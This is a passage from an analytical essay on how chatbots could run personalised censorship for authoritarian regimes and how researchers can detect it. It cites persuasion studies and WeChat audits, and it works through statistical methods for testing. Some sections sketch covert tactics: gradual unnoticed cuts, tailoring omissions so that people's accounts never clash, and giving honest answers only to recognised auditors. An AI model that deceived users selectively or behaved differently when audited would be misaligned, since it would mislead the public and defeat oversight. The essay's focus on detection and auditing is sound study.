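In these studies, people reacted to control when it arrived suddenly, took away something they valued, or contradicted evidence they already had. A patient operator could avoid sudden changes. Suppose a news service usually carries 90 to 110 critical reports a month, with an average of 100, and its operator cuts that average by another 3% each month. The first month's drop, to 97, is well within the normal variation. After three years about 33 are left, but a reader would notice only by comparing the news with old copies.

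Tailoring could also spare people the losses they would resent most. The Instagram block hit every user on the same day, which is why they filled forums with instructions for one another. Software with data on each person's habits could leave a photographer's favourite site alone and quietly degrade the newspapers that person rarely opened. It could also withdraw a popular site at different times for different users, and each might blame their own connection.

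Direct experience is harder to control, because software can't change what somebody has seen in the street. But it could use phone locations to guess who had been near a protest and give those people an accurate account, while telling everyone else that nothing had happened. The news witnesses received would then match what they had seen. They might still mention the protest to a friend who had read the false version, so the regime would depend on such conversations being as rare and ineffective as they were among the Beijing students.

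A regime can't choose when an epidemic or an earthquake happens, and a shared crisis gives millions of people a reason to look for news and some experience to check it against. A regime using chatbots would also face the trade-off in the book experiment, where the version that was hardest to notice changed far fewer choices. An operator could accept a smaller effect in each conversation and try to build it up over many, since people may consult the same assistant every day for years. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether small effects would add up, or whether users would eventually notice.

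## What a personalised, AI-run regime would look like

Nobody has found a government that gives each citizen a different account of the news, so any description of such a system is partly conjecture. But most of its parts already exist. Governments use some, companies use others, and researchers have built a few for experiments.

### The working cycle

The system would start by estimating what a person believes, what they already know and whom they talk to. Language models can do some of this from ordinary writing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o the comments of about 2,000 Reddit users and asked whether each user was a Republican or a Democrat. When they used only comments from non-political forums and relied only on the model's most confident guesses, it scored 0.80 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.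 On the site Debate.org it scored 0.69. The Reddit users had all been popular in partisan forums, so they may have been easier to classify than most people. Guessing whether someone has heard about a particular accident is a different task, and the idea that software could do it reliably is conjecture. Finding out whom a person talks to would be easier, since a messaging company already has that information.

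Next, the system would judge whether a request threatened the regime. The leaked data linked to Baidu suggest that somebody already uses a language model to sort news articles for a similar purpose. In a personalised regime, the judgement would also depend on who was asking, because a union organiser could do more with the same fact than a recluse.

The system would then choose whether to answer accurately, omit the dangerous part, slant the account, delay until interest had faded, or distract the person with something else. Existing regimes do all of these to whole populations. For example, Global Voices reports that Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to "actively spread positive energy" since 2022. Chatbots already adapt their answers to individuals. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people through its memory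 and custom instructions, and its answers moved towards the political views that the remarks implied.

Finally, the system would learn from what the person did. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a similar system for persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source chatbots about 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement. A regime could train a similar model to predict which reply would make a person stop asking.

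| Step | Already observed | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the person | Models infer political leanings from ordinary comments | Models can tell who has heard of a particular event |
| Judge the threat | Language models sort articles for opinion monitoring | The judgement depends on who is asking |
| Choose a response | Governments omit, slant, delay and distract, and chatbots adapt to users' views | Software chooses a response for each citizen to protect the regime |
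| Learn from the result | Software picks the reply most likely to persuade | Software picks the reply most likely to end someone's interest |

### Three people ask about a factory accident

Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant kills nine workers. Managers had ignored a warning about a faulty valve, and the victims' families plan to gather at the gates on Saturday. Three people ask the same chatbot what happened.

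| Who asks | What the system estimates | What it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse who treated the injured | She knows that people died and would notice a false account | Nine workers died, and the hospital responded quickly | The warning and the gathering |
| A worker at the company's other plant | He knows few details but could bring dozens of colleagues | There were casualties, and investigators will report next week | The death toll, the warning and the gathering |
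| A student in a distant city | She is mildly curious and knows nobody involved | Firefighters put out a fire at the plant, followed by news of a concert near her | The deaths, the warning and the gathering |

The worker is the person the regime most needs to keep uninformed. Delaying the information is enough in his case, because Saturday will have passed by the time the investigators report.

If the nurse and the worker compared their answers, they would notice that hers had more detail, but they wouldn't find a contradiction. The regime could achieve this by writing one full account and giving each person a selection from it. This would make comparisons less dangerous but would also rule out some useful lies. For instance, the system couldn't tell the worker that nobody had died, because one conversation with the nurse would expose the lie.

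### What software would remove

Human censors could not run such a system. If 600 million internet users each needed one decision a day, and each decision took ten seconds, the work would take about 1.7 million hours a day, or 208,000 eight-hour shifts. That is about three to four times the number of censors that King and colleagues estimated for Chinese social media companies in 2013. Those censors judged each post only once for all its readers.

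Software that can interpret meaning also has less need for crude keyword lists, and it can censor images too. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested Chinese models on a set of 200 images. According to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*, they found that the models censor politically sensitive images as well as text.

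Automation would also replace many of the people who might leak information or refuse orders. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that autocrats currently need people to carry out repression, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Truex quoted this argument in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* and asked Roberts and her co-author Jennifer Pan about it. Roberts agreed that a government using machines for surveillance might rely less on staff whose incentives differ from its own. Companies can have different incentives too, as Weibo's owner did when it disobeyed some censorship directives. A government that ran the software itself would not face that resistance.

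### What would work against it

#### Keeping the stories consistent

People who know each other can detect censorship by comparing what they have seen. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the activist Nathan Law (2026) describes a user of the messaging app WeChat who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it, which was enough to reveal the censorship. Another user tested the phrase and confirmed that the app was censoring it.

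A personalised regime could reduce this risk by giving friends the same story. Suppose a town has 10,000 people with 20 friends each, which makes 100,000 friendships. If the system assigned two versions of an event at random, half to each, about 50,000 pairs of friends would get different versions. If it assigned them by social group, and only 2% of friendships crossed between groups, about 2,000 pairs would. But control would become less personal. If the nurse and the factory worker were brother and sister, giving them the same story would mean telling the nurse less than she already knew or the worker more than was safe.

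The stories would also have to stay consistent over time. Someone who asked about the explosion this year might ask again next year, so the system would need a record of what it had told each person. Anyone who leaked that record would expose the operation.

#### Over-blocking

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no improvement in AI can free autocrats from a trade-off between missing real threats and flagging innocent people. A system that labels people or messages as risky needs a threshold, and lowering it to catch more opponents also catches more innocent people.

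Because active dissidents are rare, most alarms will be false. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch about ten real threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so 99.9% of those flagged would be innocent. The police would make many enemies if they acted on every alarm, but checking each one by hand would sacrifice the speed that made the system attractive.

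This argument is strongest where the innocent people know what has happened to them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe China's pandemic health codes, which could confine people to their homes without a clear explanation. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned some bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. People notice when they can't travel, but someone whom a chatbot has wrongly marked as dangerous might only get a dull answer about a factory and not know that a better one existed. A regime that omits and slants information can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than one that arrests people or refuses to answer them.

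The regime can't over-block without limit, because over-blocking makes a product less useful. Pan told Truex that she had asked DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the app deleted the whole conversation. A system that quietly left out the reference to Mao would have avoided this, but it would have had to identify the question as one about tourism.

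#### The ruler's own need for information

Rulers need honest information to learn which officials are failing, as in Lorentzen's model, and an AI-run regime would also need it to train its software. But people who fear punishment hide their views or use code words, so the data contain fewer examples of what the regime wants to detect. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An earlier version of the paper used an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship to show that automated censorship becomes less accurate as past repression increases, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes* (2023).

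Roberts told Truex that this weakness could matter most in a crisis, when people suddenly say things they had kept to themselves and the software has no examples to learn from. Foreign social media could supply some examples, but Law reports that in simulations the gain was too small to make up for the missing domestic data. Protesters against China's pandemic rules in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to detect.

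A regime might learn about grievances directly by reading what people ask chatbots, because they ask questions there that they would never post in public. It would lose this source if users began to suspect it was reading their questions, or if local officials changed the figures before they reached the capital. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to do this, and warn that automated reports can make distorted numbers look authoritative.

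#### Invented facts about users

A personalised system also depends on accurate profiles. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about these people had no basis in the facts or rested on stereotypes. In a small pilot with two fictional people, most of the models kept adding guesses to their stored profiles, and those that added guesses fastest rarely removed any.

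These rates probably overstate the problem for a government, because some of the tasks practically required invention and a government would have phone records and years of messages instead of three facts. But even occasional mistakes could expose the censorship. If the system wrongly placed the nurse far from the plant, it would give her the student's version, and she would know that it had left out nine deaths.

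### Does tailoring persuade people?

Personal data would be especially dangerous if they made a chatbot much more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate political and social questions for ten minutes against either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent's side were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts either, the odds were 22% higher than against that person, a difference small enough to be chance.

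The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The results still suggest that personal data improved GPT-4's odds by 49%, but the margin of error runs from a 3% loss to a 128% gain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot with personal data can out-argue people, but only weak evidence that the personal data are the reason.

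Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested written messages instead of debates. GPT-4 wrote messages on four policy issues, sometimes using up to nine facts about the reader. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points on average and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts had no clear effect. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it, and that later experiments might find a benefit.

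Their later work with a larger team found a small effect from personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence did more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

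Other experiments have given mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings didn't remove this advantage. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for charity. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals based on the wrong personal details did worse than generic ones in both. A regime with faulty profiles might therefore do better by sending everyone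 the same message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a longer experiment to test whether small hidden effects build up. They built a chatbot, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the hidden effect.

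One reason was that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw it do so. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because users who were likely to have more of these conversations did not change their minds more. Velez and colleagues suggest that passing remarks are less persuasive than sustained argument. The users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

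This is reassuring about slow persuasion, but a regime could have an easier task. Its chatbot wouldn't need to wait for an opening to hide an accident, because the user would raise the subject. It might not need to persuade anyone either, since the factory worker stays at home on Saturday if he never hears about the gathering. None of these experiments tested selective omission. Changes in opinion also don't necessarily predict what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than ten percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

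In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. A regime that tried hard to persuade people would therefore make many false statements that anyone with an outside reference could find.

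### One lie for everyone, or different ones

Comparing answers can reveal that an AI is telling people different things, but someone who disproves their own version of a tailored lie has not shown what anyone else was told. When everyone receives the same false text, comparing answers can't expose the lie, but an outside reference can disprove it for everyone at once, and they all know that others were deceived too.

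Suppose the regime gives a false account to a share *p* of the population and the true account to everyone else. The chance that two randomly chosen people received different accounts is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The chance that one randomly chosen person's account would fail a check against an outside reference is *p*.

| Share who receive the false account | Chance that two people's accounts differ | Chance that one person's account fails an outside check |
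|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing people's accounts with each other works best when the regime deceives half the population, and fails completely when it deceives everyone. Both this method and checking accounts against an outside reference need large samples when the regime deceives very few people. If it deceived 1%, a 95% chance of detection would require comparing about 150 random pairs or checking about 300 people's accounts against an outside reference. A regime could hide most easily by lying only to the few people who mattered most. Roberts raised this possibility with Truex, noting that targeting might have little effect on average but still matter for a few important people.

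The calculation assumes only two versions and ignores the noise floor, which would hide some real differences. The persuasion found in ordinary chatbot replies would also hide deliberate slant. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined 7,657 replies from five ordinary chatbots in simulated conversations and found a persuasive technique in all but three. About a third used framing, presenting the matter in a way that favoured one view. A user who noticed framing in an answer about the factory would therefore have no reason to blame the government.

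A regime could also combine the two approaches, telling everyone the same lie about the cause of the explosion and varying only what it left out for each person. People inside would then find that their accounts differed in detail but agreed on the lie, which might make them more confident in it.

### Durable or brittle?

Amodei fears that a government with powerful AI could become extremely difficult to reform or overthrow, because it would no longer depend on people who might disobey. Truex had worried that China's government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution". Both concerns cover surveillance and force as well as information, but control of information would add to them because people can't join a protest they never hear about. If no crowd gathers, the regime doesn't face the risk that soldiers will refuse to fire on it.

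Anastasopoulos and Lian think that such control would be brittle because much of its power comes from people believing that the state sees everything, and that belief collapses when they watch the technology fail. They describe a cycle in which officials tighten control, provoke anger and then abruptly loosen it, as China did when it abandoned its strict pandemic rules after the protests of late 2022. In Iran, AI-equipped cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and the government survived by using extreme violence.

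These cases count against the idea that software can predict and prevent every uprising. They are weaker evidence about hidden control of information, because the Chinese health codes and the Iranian cameras were visible, and people knew what they resented. A system that nobody has noticed doesn't depend on a reputation for seeing everything, so its mistakes could damage it only if they became visible.

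Roberts and Pan take a middle position. Both expect governments and citizens to keep adapting to each other, as they did with social media. But they point out that people are turning to a small number of AI models for information, which gives whoever controls those models more influence. Pan doubts that chatbots will persuade many people while different sources compete for their attention, but this reasoning applies less in a country where the government has blocked the competing sources.

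Exposure might not end such a regime either. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Telling them beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its effect on their beliefs by 28%, so most of its influence remained. ChatGPT was correcting their mistakes, though, and people might react more strongly to learning that their government had lied to them about deaths. But if the same chatbot were the only practical way to book a doctor or find a job, many would probably keep using it.

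## Comparing what different accounts and populations are shown

The WeChat user whose joke about immortality never reached a colleague found this out by checking what the colleague had received. Researchers have done the same on a larger scale, using accounts they set up themselves. On WeChat, they found an unusually clear case of one service applying different rules to different people.

### Messages that never arrived

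*One App, Two Systems* (2016), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, was the first systematic study of keyword and website censorship on WeChat, which then had 806 million monthly users. The researchers registered two accounts to mainland Chinese phone numbers, one to a Canadian number and one to an American number. To test words they suspected were censored, they sent them between the accounts and recorded which ones arrived.

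Some chat apps store their list of banned words inside the app, where researchers can extract it. WeChat keeps its list on the company's servers, so the team tested 26,821 keywords extracted from other apps used in China. They began by pasting a few hundred words at a time into a group chat. If WeChat blocked the message, they sent half of the list and kept halving until they found the cause, which takes eight rounds for one word among 256.

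WeChat sometimes blocked a list of words but let each word through when the researchers sent it separately, because it filtered for combinations. For example, it blocked a message in which a student mentioned having a birthday on 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown, and reading a book about democracy movements. The three terms that together triggered the block each got through when sent alone.

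The team found 174 phrases and combinations that WeChat blocked in group chats, and 96 of them concerned the 1989 crackdown. In one-to-one chats, the only blocked terms in June 2016 were two spellings of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and by August both got through. The researchers suggest that the company watched groups more closely because they could have up to 500 members. The true number of terms blocked in group chats was probably higher than 174, since this kind of test can find only words that the tester thinks to try.

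In 2013, WeChat told users when it blocked a message. By 2016 it gave no warning, and the message didn't arrive. Citizen Lab's *WeChat*, a short summary of the study, notes that neither the sender nor the recipient was likely to notice unless one of them double-checked. Two ordinary users could do that by comparing screens, which could also reveal a post that a site shows only to its author.

The foreign accounts helped researchers establish whom the rules covered. WeChat filtered keywords only for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, and it continued to do so when the owner went abroad, even if they later linked the account to a foreign number. A student who signed up in China and then moved to Toronto would therefore still face censorship that didn't apply to a classmate who signed up in Canada.

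A test of WeChat's built-in browser separated the effect of the account from that of the location. The researchers tried the million most popular websites from a Canadian account on an American network, a Chinese account on an American network and a Chinese account on a Chinese network. WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian account. About three-quarters were gambling sites, and a fifth were news and media, including the site of the journalists' group that reported on the Panama Papers. WeChat showed a caution page before opening most websites, but it let the Canadian account open all 41 without one. A random fault would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the company's lists evidently classified these sites differently for the two populations.

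Comparing accounts showed that the filtering existed and whom it covered, but not who had directed it or why. To explain why it followed people abroad, the researchers considered a programming oversight, a decision to keep all of an account's Chinese features together (including its mobile payments), and a deliberate policy of censoring Chinese citizens wherever they went, but they had no way to choose between them.

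### What foreign users' files were used for

Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* describes tests from November 2019 to January 2020 that found WeChat accounts registered outside China were exempt from censorship but not from the monitoring that supported it.

WeChat couldn't analyse every file quickly enough to block it the first time it was sent. It therefore calculated a short identifying code, called a hash, for each file and checked it against an index of banned files. It analysed unfamiliar files afterwards and added the hashes of sensitive ones to the index, so it could block them immediately the next time.

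The researchers used that index to test whether WeChat was also analysing foreigners' files. They made a new document containing banned phrases and sent it within a group of Canadian-registered accounts, where it arrived normally. They then sent the same document to a group that included a Chinese-registered account. WeChat blocked it immediately in all three trials. When the researchers had sent more than 100 new documents straight to a Chinese-registered account, WeChat had blocked none of them on first sending. The only plausible explanation was that WeChat had examined the documents when they were sent between the Canadian accounts.

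Images were harder to test because WeChat could sometimes recognise a banned picture the first time it was sent. It blocked 49 of 60 new images sent directly to a Chinese account and all 60 that had first been sent between foreign accounts. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts.

A second image test did not need statistics. The type of hash WeChat uses has a known weakness that let the researchers create harmless pictures with the same hashes as banned ones. They sent 20 banned pictures among foreign accounts, then sent the 20 harmless counterparts to the group with the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures, but it blocked none when the researchers had not sent the banned ones first.

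Foreign users had no practical way to notice any of this, since their own messages arrived, and they could not undo it. When the researchers withdrew a sensitive document immediately after sending it, WeChat still blocked it for the Chinese account an hour later in all ten trials. The researchers also requested their data from Tencent, WeChat's owner, and questioned its data protection office, but neither step revealed the monitoring. They could detect the monitoring of foreign accounts only through its effect on Chinese accounts.

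### Paired accounts, test users and donated records

WeChat's rules depended on the country code of a user's phone number. A personalised regime could use any trait it had on record. Somebody might suspect, for instance, that the chatbot in the factory example tells union members less about industrial accidents than it tells other users. There are three main ways to look for such effects.

In a paired-account test, the investigator opens two accounts that match in everything except the suspected trait. For example, one belongs to several union groups and the other to gardening groups. A third account duplicates the gardener's. All three ask the same question at the same moment, from the same network and type of phone. The investigator repeats this with many questions and several sets of accounts. Someone who doesn't know which account received which answer then records the facts in each answer.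 If the union member's answers differ from the gardener's by more than the gardener's differ from the duplicate's, union membership is the likely cause. A single answer would prove nothing, as the bouncer problem showed, but in this test the investigator controls the suspected trait.

The investigator has to guess the right trait and be able to fake it. Opening the accounts can be difficult too. Since 2014, according to Citizen Lab, China has required people to prove their identity before registering for a messaging service, so every extra account needs a real person willing to lend their name.

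Automated test users extend this method to traits that a system infers from behaviour. Software runs many accounts and gives each one a history. It might randomly assign 100 accounts to read labour news for a month and another 100 to read about football, then have all 200 ask about the explosion. Because the assignment is random, other differences between the accounts should average out. However, a month of scripted reading reproduces little of the data a real person generates. If the regime relies on phone locations, family ties or years of messages, it may treat all 200 accounts as unknown users and give them the same answer.

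Real people can donate copies of what a service has already shown them. Researchers remove names, group answers to similar questions from the same period, and compare donors who have different traits. These records reflect the profiles the system really holds, and they can reveal differences linked to a trait that nobody had thought to test. But donors' traits aren't randomly assigned. Union members, for example, may live in different towns from other donors and word their questions differently, so a difference in the answers they get could have many causes. Donated records are therefore more useful for finding a suspicious pattern than for explaining it, and paired accounts are better for testing the cause.

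Donating records can also be dangerous, because a list of someone's questions about strikes could be used against them. An export prepared by the operator contains only what the operator includes, and Tencent's reply to the researchers left out the most important information. A screenshot or a recording made by the user's own browser preserves what the person saw.

### The noise floor

Two people can get different results for reasons unrelated to information control. The service may have updated its index between their requests, sent the requests to different data centres or included one person in a trial of a new feature. Each of these adds to the noise floor.

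In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how much Google personalised its search results. They recruited 200 people to run a set of searches through their own Google accounts. At the same time, the researchers ran the same searches twice without any personal history. Differences between these two control searches could only be noise, so they subtracted them from the differences between the volunteers and the controls. About 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. In separate tests with artificial accounts, only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address had measurable effects.

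The researchers first had to remove several sources of noise. For example, Google let one search influence the next for about ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. Without that pause, a volunteer who had just searched for something else might have seemed to be getting special treatment.

The WeChat team had a similar problem with websites that were blocked at one moment and open the next, perhaps because some servers were using older lists. They retested every site on which their three set-ups disagreed and discarded it if the results ever matched. By the third retest, almost no more sites dropped out. They chose this rule because they preferred missing a real difference to reporting a false one. It suits a filter that always blocks the same sites. But if a regime withheld a report from union members only half the time, this rule would probably discard the evidence as noise.

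Comparisons of chatbot answers are much noisier than comparisons of blocked-website lists, because chatbots word their answers differently each time. Suppose that answers to two identical accounts differ on whether they mention any deaths 12% of the time, and that answers to a union member's account and a gardener's differ 15% of the time. An investigator who compared only the union member with the gardener would greatly overstate the effect of union membership. With a small sample, even the three-point difference could be due to chance.

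### How many answers and how many people

Suppose the chatbot leaves out the deaths in 5% of its answers to ordinary users and 10% of its answers to union members. The usual way to plan such a test is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The approximate number of answers needed from each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

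Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two omission rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With omission rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives about 430 answers per group.

That would be enough for one topic chosen in advance. An investigator who doesn't know what the regime is hiding might test 1,000 topics. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 50 would raise one even if the chatbot treated everyone alike. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. The risk per topic falls to 0.005%, the 1.96 in the formula rises to about 4.06, and each group needs about 1,320 answers per topic. For two groups and 1,000 topics, that comes to 2.64 million answers.

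| Omission rates in the two groups | Answers per group, one topic | Answers per group and topic, 1,000 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 70 | 220 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,320 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 | 24,900 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 4,770 |

In the last row, the gap is still five percentage points, but the answers are noisier because the chatbot leaves out the deaths about half the time for everyone. Detecting the gap then takes more than three times as many answers.

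These figures also assume that the answers are independent. If all 430 answers came from five accounts, one unusual account could create a difference or hide one. A group of friends couldn't collect 2.64 million answers, but a company easily could, and a well-funded laboratory might.

Investigators need even more people if the regime targets very few. Suppose it singles out one person in 10,000, which would be 60,000 people in a country with 600 million internet users. Investigators would then need about 30,000 random volunteers to have a 95% chance of including at least one target, since the chance that *n* volunteers include none is 0.9999 raised to the power *n*.

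Recognising a target is also much harder than including one in the sample. A sample of 30,000 volunteers would include three targets on average. If innocent variation made 1% of the others look suspicious, investigators would also have about 300 false leads to check.

They could do better by recruiting the people a regime is most likely to target. If it targeted one union organiser in 100, recruiting about 300 would give the same 95% chance of including a target. But those organisers would also have the most to lose by handing over their records.

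### Who can see the platforms' own data

Platforms hold much better evidence than outsiders can collect, including the profiles they keep and the rules they apply. Outsiders have been losing access to what the companies used to share. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

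In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now gives researchers a legal right to request data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Under one of its two routes, researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can apply directly to the company for data that is already public on the service. They must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data (European Commission, 2025).

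The other route gives access to data that the public can't see, but only to researchers vetted by a national regulator. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a lecture about this process by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. The data might include how a platform profiles individual users, how it flags problematic content, and which new features it is testing on which users. With such records, an investigator might be able to read a rule directly instead of inferring it from thousands of answers.

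So far the vetted route has produced no data. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms because their European bases are in Ireland, rejected the request on five of seven criteria. One reason was that the applicants, who worked full-time at universities, hadn't proved that they were researchers, because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

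Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for access to platform data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes an EU official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In mid-September, Bruns noted that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. Researchers must also apply separately for each platform and work out for themselves what data to request, because the platforms' published catalogues are superficial.

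The Commission can enforce the law by fining a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act*. It has already fined X while enforcing the Act, including the duty to share public data. The first applications may have been slow because everyone was learning the procedure.

Chatbots are only beginning to come under these rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that this covers ChatGPT's search function, while the status of ordinary chat remains unsettled. Even so, access to public data under these rules would probably reveal little about personalised answers,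 because most chatbot conversations are private.

Article 40 also covers only risks within the EU, and it relies on a regulator that wants to expose a platform's failings. Under an information control regime, the government that ordered the censorship would also decide who could inspect it. Citizens would have only accounts, test users and whatever records people dared to share.

### Differences with innocent causes, and lies without differences

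Pooling answers from many accounts can expose an omission that affects only some of them. If even one account receives the report that nine workers died, the investigator can check how many others received it. But a fact that the regime withholds from everyone will be missing from the pool, and a lie told to everyone will look like agreement, unless the investigator can find the truth by comparing answers across languages or with foreign services.

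Many differences found by comparing accounts are harmless. In 2015, WeChat celebrated Martin Luther King Day by showing falling American flags to anyone who typed "civil rights". The company intended this only for users in the United States but accidentally turned it on in China too. If the feature had worked as intended, a test comparing accounts in the two countries would have found different responses to a political phrase, caused only by a holiday greeting. Services also vary their answers by location, language, national law and past interests, and users often want them to.

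An investigator can partly allow for this by testing subjects that the regime has no reason to hide. Suppose the chatbot omits an important fact about strikes in 12% of its answers to union members and 6% of its answers to others. For football injuries, the rates are 7% and 6%. Union members seem to get slightly shorter answers about everything, which accounts for one point of the six-point gap on strikes. The other five points need another explanation, which could still be innocent. For instance, the chatbot might assume that union members already know the basic facts about a strike. The investigator could test that by checking whether the missing facts are the basic ones or the time and place of the next meeting.

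### When the operator recognises the auditor

All of these tests assume that the system treats the investigator like anyone else. An operator who can tell who is testing can give that person honest answers and keep censoring everyone else. The audit would then find nothing, and the operator could cite it as proof of good behaviour. Operators can also remove the testers. WeChat has suspended or banned accounts for testing its censorship, so the team studying its files limited the number of images they sent.

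The risk of being recognised is greatest for tests that look least like ordinary life, and the calculations above require such tests, with thousands of repeated questions on sensitive subjects. Adding questions to overcome the noise floor makes an investigator easier to recognise. A large audit that finds no difference is therefore weaker evidence than its sample size suggests, but any difference it does find still counts as evidence.

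Donated records help because people created them before anyone had chosen them for a study. When the nurse asked about the explosion, nothing marked the question as part of an audit. To prevent later donations from exposing the censorship, an operator would have to treat every possible donor honestly all the time, which would largely defeat the censorship's purpose.

This advantage applies mainly to old records. Once someone installs a recording tool or joins a known project, the operator may be able to identify them and change what they receive. The most useful donations would be copies that people kept for their own reasons, such as screenshots sent to a relative, but few people save a dull answer that raised no suspicion.

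## Comparing chatbots' answers across languages, countries and developers

Asking a chatbot the same question in another language, changing the country it concerns, or putting it to another company's chatbot may reveal a political slant. These tests can work even when a chatbot gives every user the same slanted answer, which comparing answers between users would not reveal. Researchers have tried all three and found political slant in American chatbots as well as Chinese ones.

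### How state media reach foreign chatbots

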